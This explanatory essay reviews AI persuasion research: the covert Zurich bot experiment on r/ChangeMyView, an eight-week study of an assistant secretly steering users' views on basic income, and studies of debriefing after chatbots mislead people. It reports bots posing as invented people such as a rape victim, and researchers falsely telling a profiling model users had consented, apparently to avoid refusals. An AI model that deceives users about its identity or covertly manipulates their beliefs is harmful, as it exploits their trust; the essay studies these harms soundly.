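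In 2014, researchers at Facebook and Cornell University reported on an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in 2012, Facebook had hidden some cheerful posts from one group and some gloomy posts from another. People who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote slightly less cheerfully, although the largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. The users had agreed only to the site's general data policy, and Cornell's review board had decided it did not need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about consent, and Facebook introduced an internal review process for its research.

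In October 2014, political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth sent flyers to about 100,000 Montana voters before an officially nonpartisan state supreme court election. The flyers carried the state seal and placed the candidates on a liberal-to-conservative scale alongside Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. The presidents of both universities wrote to the voters to apologise, and Montana's campaign regulator later found that the study had broken state disclosure rules. The study also contributed to the debate that led to the American Political Science Association's 2020 guidance on research that could affect political processes.

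### AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team secretly posted AI-written replies there. Before the experiment ended, the researchers, who have stayed anonymous, drafted an extended abstract about it, *Can AI Change Your View?*

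They randomly assigned each eligible post to one of three kinds of AI persuader:

- **Generic.** The model saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalised.** The model also received guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned.** The researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on replies that had changed minds on the forum in the past.

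The software wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model chose among them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content. One of the team's accounts then posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

When a reply makes a poster reconsider, the poster can award it a "delta". The personalised persuader earned one for 18.0 per cent of its replies, the generic one for 16.8 per cent and the community-aligned one for 9.0 per cent. Among human replies that responded directly to a post, the share was 2.7 per cent. The researchers therefore reported that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

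In many of its replies, the AI posed as a person with an invented identity. The forum's moderators listed examples in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that another account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that one reply argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The researchers' check for harmful content must therefore have been fairly permissive.

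In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the replies. About 43 per cent claimed a personal identity or background in the first person, and 65 per cent appealed to personal experience. The released archive does not show which persuader wrote which reply, so Jaidka and Ahmed could not test whether personalisation led to more invented identities.

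In their instructions to the model that profiled users, the researchers also falsely stated that those users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They may have done this to keep the model from refusing.

### How the published counts fit together

The researchers began with 34 accounts, but 21 were "shadow-banned" within two weeks, so other users could no longer see their posts. The remaining 13 posted about 10 to 15 times a day, the researchers said in comments reported in The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). If that was their combined rate, they would have produced roughly 1,200 to 1,800 comments in four months. The published totals, which count different things, fall within or close to that range.

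| Published count | Where it appears | What it probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,061 posts | *Can AI Change Your View?* | Posts with an AI reply when the researchers drafted the abstract |
| 478 posts | *Can AI Change Your View?* | The same posts, without those later deleted |
| 1,783 comments, 137 deltas | The Decoder | Everything the accounts posted during the experiment |
| About 1,700 comments | The Washington Post | The moderators' rounded version of that total |
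| 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads | Jaidka and Ahmed | Comments that survived in the released archive |

Follow-up replies explain little of the difference, because the archive contains almost exactly one comment per thread. An early cut-off date for the abstract and later removals are more likely explanations. The archive also spans five Reddit forums, so some of its comments may not have been part of the experiment.

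Counting the deleted posts could change the main result. The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts, or 55 per cent, and based their success rates on the other 478. If the three conditions were about equal in size, those 478 posts produced around 70 deltas. If the dropped posts produced none, the success rate across all 1,061 would be 6.6 per cent. The Decoder's totals of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments give a similar rate of 7.7 per cent. Both are between two and three times the human rate.

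The dropped posts may have been less promising. According to *Winning Arguments* (2016), the forum's moderators require people who post an opinion to explain it and respond promptly to challengers. People who ignore the replies are unlikely to award deltas, and moderators are more likely to remove their posts. The lower figures would be fair if the human rate included replies to deleted posts, and the higher ones if it excluded them. The researchers did not state in the abstract whether the human rate included those replies.

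### Advice, objections and the decision not to publish

An ethics committee at Zurich had reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. They wrote in their abstract that the committee had approved the study. The moderators also say that the team switched from the values-based arguments the committee had considered to personalised ones without consulting it again.

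The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after finishing it. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its response and informed the forum's users on 26 April. They objected to the profiling as well as the deception, and said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They also argued that publishing the results would encourage others to experiment on the forum. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving unwitting users.

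Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert, a Cornell researcher, asks whether people will still trust that they are arguing with humans, and whether the community can do its job if they don't. An ethics board that considers only risks to individuals could miss this harm to the forum. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) argues that experiments on social media now also raise questions of contract, privacy law and platform policy that research ethics committees were not developed to answer.

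The researchers argued that the secrecy was necessary because people who meet a malicious bot don't know it is trying to persuade them, and consenting participants cannot show how people behave in that situation. They added that users of this forum ask for arguments against their views, and that the study's dozen or so comments a day were negligible among about 7,000. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it judged the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress.

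The defence is strongest on the narrow point that telling people about the bots would have changed what the study measured. That point does not justify having the bots pose as rape survivors. An AI account could have argued from public evidence without revealing that it was AI, and the experiment would have tested covert persuasion just as well. Low risk does not settle the question of consent either. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that research participants provide a service, so researchers must inform them of the risks even when those are low.

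The researchers eventually decided not to publish. They apologised to the forum's users and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The extended abstract is still available because Retraction Watch kept a copy.

### What the Reddit result can support

The researchers randomly assigned posts to different AI persuaders, but they did not randomly assign anyone to receive an AI reply instead of a human one. The comparison between AI persuaders is therefore better evidence than the comparison between AI and human replies, although deletions after assignment could have unbalanced the groups. Guessing people's personal traits, which caused some of the greatest anger, had no detectable benefit. The success rate was 18.0 per cent with the guesses (confidence interval 13 to 25 per cent) and 16.8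 per cent without them (12 to 23 per cent).

The comparison with humans is harder to interpret. The 2.7 per cent figure covers everyone who replied to a post, including people who wrote one quick sentence, while the AI replies had a median length of 226 words and were each the best of 16 drafts. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual users who commented often. The personalised AI outperformed 99 per cent of them, and 98 per cent of those with a strong record of earning deltas. The results also held when the researchers adjusted for how quickly each reply appeared. Casual commenters therefore probably don't account for the whole advantage.

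Experiments with consenting participants make it more plausible that the Reddit bots had some advantage. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations, and the AI was reliably more persuasive. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. If the same is true on Reddit, some of the bots' success came from producing long, detailed arguments within minutes.

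Some of the AI's persuasiveness may also have come from lying. Human commenters can invent a traumatic past too, but probably far fewer than 43 per cent of their replies contain an invented identity. The study therefore compared AI that was free to fabricate experience with people who mostly did not, so its results cannot separate skill at arguing from willingness to deceive.

A delta is also an imprecise measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026) notes that it can mark a full reversal, a modified position, or a concession that the other side has a good point. In an example that the Zurich researchers reproduced, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects awarded a delta and thanked the commenter for raising factors they had ignored, which is well short of abandoning the proposal. Users did not rate their beliefs before and after, so the result cannot be converted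 into an SD effect, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

The study also lacked a group that knew the replies came from AI, so it cannot show whether secrecy affected how persuasive the bots were. The researchers reported that no user had suspected the accounts of using AI. But most of the accounts had disappeared from view within two weeks, and a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of them before the researchers came forward.

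The result supports the claim that AI can win concessions from people who have asked for counterarguments, and can do so more often than most human commenters. This claim is fairly modest, because a forum devoted to changing one's mind is about as favourable a setting as a persuader could find.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week field experiment that measured what happens when an assistant tries to change users' politics without being asked, during conversations about other things.

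The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants used a custom-built assistant with web search and the other usual features. They spent about four weeks getting used to it before the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

- The **stealth** group (1,422 people) used an assistant that argued against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Supporters heard arguments against it and opponents heard arguments for it.
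- The **control** group (1,106 people) used the ordinary assistant.
- The **single-conversation** group (632 people) used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The assistant had a mild hidden instruction to mention basic income briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when it was relevant. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

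At the end, participants answered three questions about basic income. The eight weeks of covert arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 SD in the intended direction, which was barely statistically significant, while the single overt conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the overt conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points and the covert arguments shifted it by about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

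### Correcting for exposure

The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had seen the subject mentioned, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even with these additions, 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention. When the assistant did bring up basic income, it sometimes described both sides instead of arguing for one.

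To estimate the effect on people who did receive an argument, the researchers divided the average effect by the share whom the instruction had exposed:

average effect = share exposed × effect on those exposed

Among people who completed the final survey, the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side was 51 percentage points higher in the stealth group. Dividing 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 SD on people who had such a conversation because they were in that group. This assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through these conversations and did not make anyone less likely to have one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from zero to 0.14 SD.

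The overt conversation was roughly ten times as effective as the covert campaign. Missed exposure accounts for a factor of about two, and the remaining factor of five reflects weaker persuasion among people who did receive the message. If each exposed person had moved as far as people did after the overt conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, which is more than five times the observed effect.

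In a typical covert conversation where the assistant raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled only 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Arguments against basic income also often began by acknowledging its benefits. Repeating the messages did not obviously make up for their brevity or these concessions. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had the most openings for the topic received 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest openings, but the two groups' opinions moved by similar amounts.

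The delay before measurement probably matters too. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, whereas some covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among participants whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. Participants' own behaviour determined who was in this group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

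An earlier trial on the same platform supports the same conclusion. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health; for the rest, it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to a statistically insignificant 0.03 SD after about nine. So an assistant can persuade people without disclosing its aim if they spend a conversation on the subject. If the effect of the overt conversation about basic income had faded at the same rate, it would have dropped from 0.36 SD to about 0.21 SD in three weeks and 0.06 SD in nine. The topics differ and the later estimates are noisy, but differences in timing and length, rather than secrecy, could explain much of the gap between overt and covert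 persuasion.

### What advance consent allowed

The Zurich researchers and Velez and colleagues both hid an AI's persuasive aim, but only Velez and colleagues first asked people to join a study. Because those participants had accepted a general warning about persuasive information, the American review boards did not have to decide whether to waive consent.

Consent also produced better data. Because people had enrolled, the researchers could measure their opinions beforehand, pay them to answer surveys, and compare them with a control group. They could also read the transcripts to see who had received an argument. The Zurich team could do little of this, and some forum users questioned whether the team knew that the accounts replying to its bots belonged to humans.

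But the consenting users differed from ordinary ones. Fewer than one in a thousand people invited to the study enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters overall. They also knew they were in a study. Their assistant was openly an AI, so the experiment does not show what happens when a bot poses as a person.

The researchers chose basic income as a topic on which persuasion was unlikely to hurt anyone. Reasonable people disagree about it, and someone who changes their mind has not necessarily been misled. The social media trial came closer to harmful persuasion, because the assistant emphasised benefits to mental health and did not volunteer the risks. The researchers told it to stop arguing if a user showed signs of distress. Eight weeks after the first survey, participants who had heard the one-sided case were still slightly less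 likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 SD.

Velez and colleagues describe their consent procedure and a system for alerting staff to unsafe conversations, but they do not describe a debriefing, so it is unclear whether participants ever learned that the assistant had been arguing against them. Shen and colleagues revealed their chatbots' hidden incentives in a debriefing and also ruled out scenarios involving extreme or illegal harms.

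If participants in the eight-week study were not debriefed, those who had the overt conversation would have had the most to learn from a debriefing, because their opinions had changed ten times as much as those in the covert condition. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later to measure whether both effects lasted, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows whether the overt conversation's 0.36 SD effect lasted that long.

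### Two readings of a small effect

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive AI poses to democracy, because those experiments guarantee a conversation that seldom happens otherwise. They note that elections and voting came up in about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01 per cent. Their own design made persuasion more likely, since they chose a subject on which few people have firm views, paid participants to keep talking, and changed the home page when too few openings for persuasion arose.

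The stealth group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased (by about 0.12 SD) and more intent on persuading them (by about 0.13 SD). They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they had not used it less during the study. A company that pushed harder would risk losing more customers. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign of AI persuasion in the real world.

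A more worrying reading is that the experiment tested only a mild form of persuasion. The researchers gave the assistant a restrained instruction, did not retrain the model to be more persuasive, and did not give it slanted sources. They acknowledge that a company could go further in each of these ways, and that its users might trust an assistant more after years of use than after a month. A company could also steer many opinions at once, not just one.

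Fear of being noticed may also fail to restrain some persuaders. People who had the overt conversation were far more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (a difference of 1.55 SD), but it still changed their minds. Detection therefore does not stop persuasion from working. It mainly gives users a reason to leave, which matters to a company with competitors but would matter less to a government that controls the only assistant its citizens can use.

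Small effects can also add up across a large audience. The researchers estimated a 1 per cent shift for the $1,500 proposal. If a million voters in one state used the same assistant and it moved 1 per cent of them, that would be 10,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. But the true shift could be zero, and views on a presidential candidate are usually much harder to change than views on basic income.

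The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different quantities. Survey experiments estimate the effect of having a persuasive conversation, and nothing in the eight-week study suggests that these estimates are far off for opinions measured immediately afterwards. They overstate the effect on a whole population only if we assume that everyone has such a conversation. That is a poor assumption for an assistant that people use to plan trips and fix spreadsheets. It is more reasonable for r/ChangeMyView, where people ask others to challenge their views, and perhaps for companion chatbots that people talk to every day about their beliefs and worries, though neither experiment tested a companion of that kind.

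## Whether debriefing reverses the beliefs an experiment creates

Ethics boards can approve experiments like the ones on conspiracy theories partly because the researchers correct everyone they mislead. This assumes that people go back to roughly what they believed before once they learn in a debriefing that a claim was false. Psychologists began testing this assumption in the 1970s, and the early results were discouraging.

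### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with a total of 204 female high school and university students. The task was to tell genuine suicide notes from invented ones, supposedly a measure of sensitivity to other people. The researchers decided in advance which students to tell they had done well and which to tell they had done badly, and later revealed this. The students understood and accepted the explanation, but those told they had done well still rated their ability higher than those told they had done badly, and expected to do better next time. Observers who had watched everything, including the debriefing, made the same mistake.

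An ordinary "outcome" debriefing, which revealed only that the scores were fake, did not remove the students' false beliefs about themselves. A longer "process" debriefing, which also explained how impressions can outlast the evidence for them, generally did.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, proposed that a belief can survive the loss of its only evidence because people quickly think of reasons why it would be true, and those reasons don't depend on the original evidence. They gave students two invented case histories, one of a good firefighter and one of a bad one. Half the students read that the good firefighter liked taking risks, and the other half read that he was cautious. A student in the first group might reason that firefighters have to brave danger to save lives, which still sounds sensible after the researchers admit that they made the firefighter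 up.

In their second experiment, some of the 60 students learned in a debriefing that the cases were fictitious, and some of those had first written an explanation of the pattern. Everyone then predicted how much more often good firefighters than bad ones would choose the risky option on new questions. Without a debriefing, the predictions of students who had read opposite versions of the cases differed by about 81 percentage points. Debriefing cut the difference to 36 points among students who had not written an explanation, but only to 68 among those who had.

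The reversal ratio expresses such results on a common scale. It is the fall in belief after debriefing divided by the rise that the persuasion caused, so 0 means that debriefing did nothing, 1 means that it undid the whole effect, and anything above 1 means that it overshot. Where separate groups do and do not receive a debriefing, the calculation is:

reversal ratio = (effect without debriefing − effect remaining after debriefing) / effect without debriefing

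For the firefighter predictions, the ratio was 0.55 for debriefing alone and 0.16 for debriefing after a written explanation. The 0.16 is probably too low, because writing an explanation may have strengthened the belief before the debriefing, and the second experiment had no group that wrote an explanation but wasn't debriefed. In the first experiment, where everyone wrote an explanation, the ratio was 0.29. Each group in the second experiment had only ten students, so all these ratios are rough.

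Anderson and colleagues thought that holding on to a belief can be rational even after the evidence for it turns out to be fictitious, because the evidence may have led someone to think of a good argument that doesn't depend on it. But their students held on to opposite conclusions, depending on which booklet they had happened to receive, and these could not both be right. One student who had read that risk-takers succeed even warned the experimenters that they would never convince anyone of the reverse.

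Conversations with chatbots may encourage this kind of reasoning. In the conspiracy experiments, participants wrote down their reasons for half believing a theory before the chatbot said anything, and some developed the theory further in their own messages. A correction that rebuts only the chatbot's claims would not address the participants' own reasons.

People also find it hard to give up an explanation when nothing replaces it. Someone who reads that arson caused a fire, and then that it did not, has no other explanation for the fire and may keep thinking about arson. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that even detailed corrections rarely remove every effect of a false claim, and that they work better when they supply another explanation.

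### Attitudes and moods after a correction

A correction can also change a belief without removing the attitude the belief created. In three experiments, Thorson (2016, *Belief Echoes*) found that negative political information continued to affect attitudes after a correction had discredited it, even when the correction came immediately.

Thorson's earlier dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), describes two ways a false story can keep affecting attitudes after it is corrected. Suppose a voter hears that a candidate took a bribe and then learns that the story is false. The voter may still dislike the candidate because the accusation made a stronger impression than the correction. Or the voter may reason that a candidate who attracts such stories has probably done something else wrong. Thorson found this second response more often when the false story fitted the person's politics.

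Most studies of debriefing measure only whether people still believe the false claim, so they would count a voter as fully corrected even if the claim still affected her attitude toward the candidate. This matters for experiments on candidates because that attitude is what affects the vote.

Debriefing may be even less effective at reversing bad feelings. In a doctoral dissertation, Miketta found that when an experiment threatened people's self-esteem, the after-effects lasted a day or longer despite a debriefing. Another experiment made people feel excluded from a virtual ball-tossing game, and the kind of debriefing reputed to be most effective did not restore their mood. A chatbot that encourages people to blame themselves, as one did in the manipulation experiment by Sabour and colleagues, might have similar after-effects even if people no longer believe its advice.

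### Comparing debriefed and undebriefed groups

To test whether a debriefing works, researchers need to compare people who have had one with people who have not. Clayton and colleagues randomly varied whether the debriefing came before or after the questions about belief, so everyone who saw misinformation was still debriefed. They repeated two well-known experiments, on COVID-19 vaccines and on elections, with 1,827 participants. One group saw misinformation and answered the questions before the debriefing, another saw the same misinformation but had the debriefing first, and a third saw placebo content.

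Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher than in the placebo group among people not yet debriefed, and 8.4 points higher among those already debriefed. The reversal ratio is therefore (14.3 − 8.4) / 14.3, or about 0.4.

The 5.9-point difference between the debriefed and undebriefed groups was not statistically significant. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 13 points, so the debriefing may have done nothing or may have removed most of the effect. It fairly clearly did not remove all of it, because people who had been through a standard debriefing were still 8.4 points more hesitant than people who had never seen the misinformation, a difference nearly three times its standard error.

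The election misinformation had no overall effect for debriefing to reverse, although debriefing failed on several measures among Republicans. In a further experiment with 1,739 people, Clayton and colleagues used non-political myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. Standard debriefing worked more consistently for these myths, probably because few people have strong feelings about them.

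The researchers then tried to design a better debriefing. Debriefing people sooner helped Democrats but not the sample as a whole. The procedure that worked gave participants a detailed fact-check straight after the outcome questions, then required them to click a button to affirm a statement. The statement began, "I affirm that I know I was exposed to false information", and went on to reject the particular claim they had seen. In two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this procedure made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, an effect of about 1.25 SD. The standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

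Part of that improvement may reflect compliance. People who have just clicked a button to affirm that a claim is baseless will probably not say a moment later that they believe it, even if they do. Clayton and colleagues call for research on whether the change is sincere and lasting. They also tested the elements together, so it is unclear whether the fact-check would have worked as well without the button.

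A compulsory statement also has to be accurate. One version said that there was no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese laboratory. Deliberate creation is different from a laboratory accident, but American intelligence agencies disagree about whether an accident started the pandemic, and a participant who had followed that dispute might reasonably have hesitated to click.

### Fake news and invented memories

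Other researchers have had much more success. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up 1,547 readers of an Irish news website a week after showing each of them four true stories and two of four fake stories about COVID-19. The fake stories were that chilli peppers slow the virus, that coffee protects against severe illness, that a drug company was hiding a vaccine's complications, and that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica.

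In the debriefing, the researchers showed people their two fake stories again, said they had fabricated each one, and gave accurate information on the subject. They also explained how easily false memories and beliefs form.

A week later, the average truth rating of fake stories had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share that people claimed to remember from outside the study had fallen from 12 to about 7 per cent. People rated the fake stories they had seen before as less true (18.9) than new ones (22.1). They were also no more likely to plan to act on the stories they had seen, and were slightly less inclined to drink more coffee. Greene and Murphy looked for a "sleeper effect", in which people forget a correction faster than the claim it corrected, and found no sign of one in these plans.

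After a second debriefing at the end of the follow-up, about 22 per cent of participants still believed the app story, compared with 5 per cent for the chilli pepper story. The app story had also been the most believable of the four at the start.

Debriefing has even worked on false memories of childhood. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) used details from relatives to try to convince 123 people that they had once got lost in a shopping centre. After a survey and two interviews, 52 per cent believed it had happened without remembering it, and another 13.8 per cent said they remembered it. The interviewer then explained that the researchers had invented the event. The share who believed without remembering fell at once to 6.8 per cent and was 8 per cent three days later. The share who reported a memory fell more slowly, to 11 per cent immediately and 6 per cent after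 three days.

Most of the people who still had the memory right after the debriefing no longer believed it was real. Psychologists call this a nonbelieved memory, like an adult's memory of seeing Santa Claus. Some of those who still believed it may have been right, since children do get lost in shops and parents forget.

Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) used doctored videos to separate belief from memory in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*. Their 20 participants copied simple actions, such as saluting, and two days later watched footage suggesting they had also performed other actions. About four hours later, the researchers told them the footage was doctored. Participants' belief that they had performed the faked actions then fell to the level for actions that had never come up, but their memories of the faked actions remained stronger than for those other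 actions.

### Why the results differ

The topic explains some of the difference between these studies, because vaccines and elections divide Americans politically and coffee does not. But Greene and Murphy's debriefing also worked for a story about a vaccine cover-up, so politics cannot be the whole explanation. Fewer than a tenth of their participants believed that story before the debriefing, which left much less belief to reverse than in Clayton and colleagues' experiment.

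Wording probably matters more. Clayton and colleagues describe standard debriefings as often vague and easy to click past, whereas Greene and Murphy went through each false story in turn. It may also help that Greene and Murphy had made the stories up themselves, because a researcher who admits inventing a claim discredits its only source. When a researcher denies a rumour already in circulation, participants have to weigh that denial against other sources, which may include people they trust.

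The studies also measured belief at different times and used different comparisons. Clayton and colleagues asked their questions within minutes and included a group that never saw the misinformation. Greene and Murphy waited a week, by which time people would have forgotten some of what they read even without a debriefing. They debriefed everyone because they were reluctant to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic. Forgetting alone would hardly make people rate a story they had seen as less true than one they had not, so the debriefing presumably had some effect. But without an undebriefed group, we can't tell how much of the overall fall in belief it caused.

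The people who came back may also have been unusually receptive, since anyone who resented the deception could easily skip the follow-up. Of the 4,228 people who completed the original study, about 41 per cent completed the follow-up.

### Corrective conversations with an AI

Costello and colleagues used a more elaborate debriefing than any of these. Participants read a written notice, then talked with a second chatbot that rebutted the first one's false claims. The researchers also instructed the second chatbot to acknowledge the experience without judgement and to suggest ways of thinking critically in future. In the first experiment, both chatbots ran on the model without safeguards.

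After debriefing, belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving participants 5.8 and 3.2 points below where they had started. The falls were about 1.4 and 1.3 times as large as the earlier rises of 13.6 and 11.9 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reported falls of 17.7 and 14.6 points, which are still larger than those rises.

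The table compares these ratios with others calculated from published results. The calculation for the shopping-centre study assumes that nobody had the belief or memory beforehand. The calculation for the doctored videos subtracts participants' ratings of actions that had never come up.

| Study | What participants rated | Basis of comparison | Reversal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, debriefing alone | Predictions about firefighters | Separate undebriefed group | 0.55 |
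| Anderson and colleagues, explanation written first | Predictions about firefighters | Separate undebriefed group | 0.16 |
| Clayton and colleagues, standard debriefing | Vaccine hesitancy | Separate undebriefed group | 0.41 |
| Greene and colleagues, immediately | Belief in getting lost | Same people before debriefing | 0.87 |
| Greene and colleagues, three days later | Memory of getting lost | Same people before debriefing | 0.57 |
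| Clark and colleagues | Belief in faked actions | Same people before debriefing | 1.05 |
| Clark and colleagues | Memory of faked actions | Same people before debriefing | 0.66 |
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Same people before debriefing | 1.41 |
| Costello and colleagues, second experiment | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Same people before debriefing | 1.29 |

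These ratios do not show that an AI's correction is three times as effective as an ordinary one. All the ratios below 0.6 for beliefs come from studies that compared separate groups, while all the ratios above 0.8 come from studies that asked the same people twice. People who are asked a question again after learning that their first answer relied on false information can easily guess what the researchers hope to hear. The studies that asked people twice also used more specific corrections, so it is hard to separate the effect of the measurement method from that of the debriefing's quality. In a randomized comparison, Clayton and colleagues' improved procedure did far better than a standard debriefing, which suggests that quality matters too.

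### How far to trust the AI result

Every participant in the misled groups received the correction, so there is no uncorrected group to show what would have happened without it. Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment has the same limitation, because they gave a corrective conversation to both groups, including the people who had heard the case against a theory.

A control group would probably not overturn the basic finding. The effects of persuasion do fade, but in the field trial of a chatbot that praised social media they took weeks to do so. It is hard to see what besides the debriefing would have cut belief by 19 points in the few minutes between two ratings. A control group would be more useful for separating the effect of the conversation from that of the written notice before it. The single sentence admitting that the AI had lied may have caused most of the fall.

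Researchers could repeat Clayton and colleagues' design but randomly assign participants to give their final rating before the notice, between the notice and the corrective conversation, or after both. Comparing the groups would show how much each step changed the ratings. Everyone would still be corrected before leaving, with a delay of at most a few minutes.

It is less certain that the final ratings were sincere. Costello and colleagues cite work by Mummolo and Peterson, who found that telling survey participants what the researchers expected hardly changed their answers. That finding is more reassuring about the ratings people gave straight after the persuasion than about those they gave after the correction, because by then they had confirmed in a comprehension check that some of what they had heard was false. They may also have wanted to look less gullible. In the shopping-centre study,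 17 per cent of people later said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer.

The ratings also came within minutes of the correction, so they don't show whether its effect lasts. There is some reason to expect that it would. In experiments that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, AI conversations that argued against people's conspiracy beliefs still had an effect two months later. Greene and Murphy describe a study in which people who had received a specific debriefing were less likely than newcomers to form false memories six months later. But neither study involved people whom a chatbot had just persuaded of the opposite, and such people might remember the vivid false story longer than its rebuttal.

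Averages can also hide people for whom the correction did not work. A group that ends 6 points below its starting level could include many who fell by 20 points and a few who stayed 30 points above where they began. An ethics board should want to know how many people left with a stronger belief than they arrived with, which cannot be worked out from the average.

### Ending below the starting point

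Some of the persuasion's effect may remain even when the reversal ratio is above 1, meaning that the correction lowered belief by more than the persuasion had raised it. In the first experiment, people who heard the case for a theory and then a correction ended 5.8 points below where they had started, while people who heard only the case against it ended 12.1 points below. In the second experiment, the figures were 3.2 and 12.9.

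If the corrective conversation was as powerful as an ordinary debunking one, it should have lowered misled participants' belief to the same level, and the gaps of 6.3 and 9.7 points would be what remained of the persuasion. That is nearly half of the original 13.6-point rise in the first experiment and about four-fifths of the 11.9-point rise in the second. But the correction may well have been less powerful, since its main task was to rebut particular claims and participants could leave after a single message. The gaps therefore don't measure lasting influence, but they do show that someone can end up less convinced than at the start and still be affected by having been misled.

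The optimistic explanation for why belief fell below its starting level is that people became better informed. Nearly all the theories were false, so lower belief was usually more accurate, and the corrective chatbot gave participants facts they had not known before. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that debunking became much less effective only when they told the AI to argue without factual evidence. This suggests that people respond to the content of what an AI tells them.

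Alternatively, they may have become more suspicious of everything. A person who has just learned that a fluent, friendly chatbot was lying might doubt any surprising claim, true or false. Several results fit this explanation. A week after Greene and Murphy's debriefing, people were less inclined to believe or remember fake stories they had never seen before, but they were no better at distinguishing memories of true stories from memories of fake ones. In Clark and colleagues' study of doctored videos, participants also became a little less sure of actions they really had performed, and their average belief fell from 7.15 to 6.48 on an eight-point scale. Only 20 people took part, and some of that drop may be ordinary forgetting.

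In Costello and colleagues' third experiment, few of the chatbot's claims were false, but belief in the theory still fell considerably after the debriefing. The correction must therefore have done more than withdraw falsehoods. It may have given people new evidence against the theory or missing context for the true claims, or it may have made them distrust the whole conversation.

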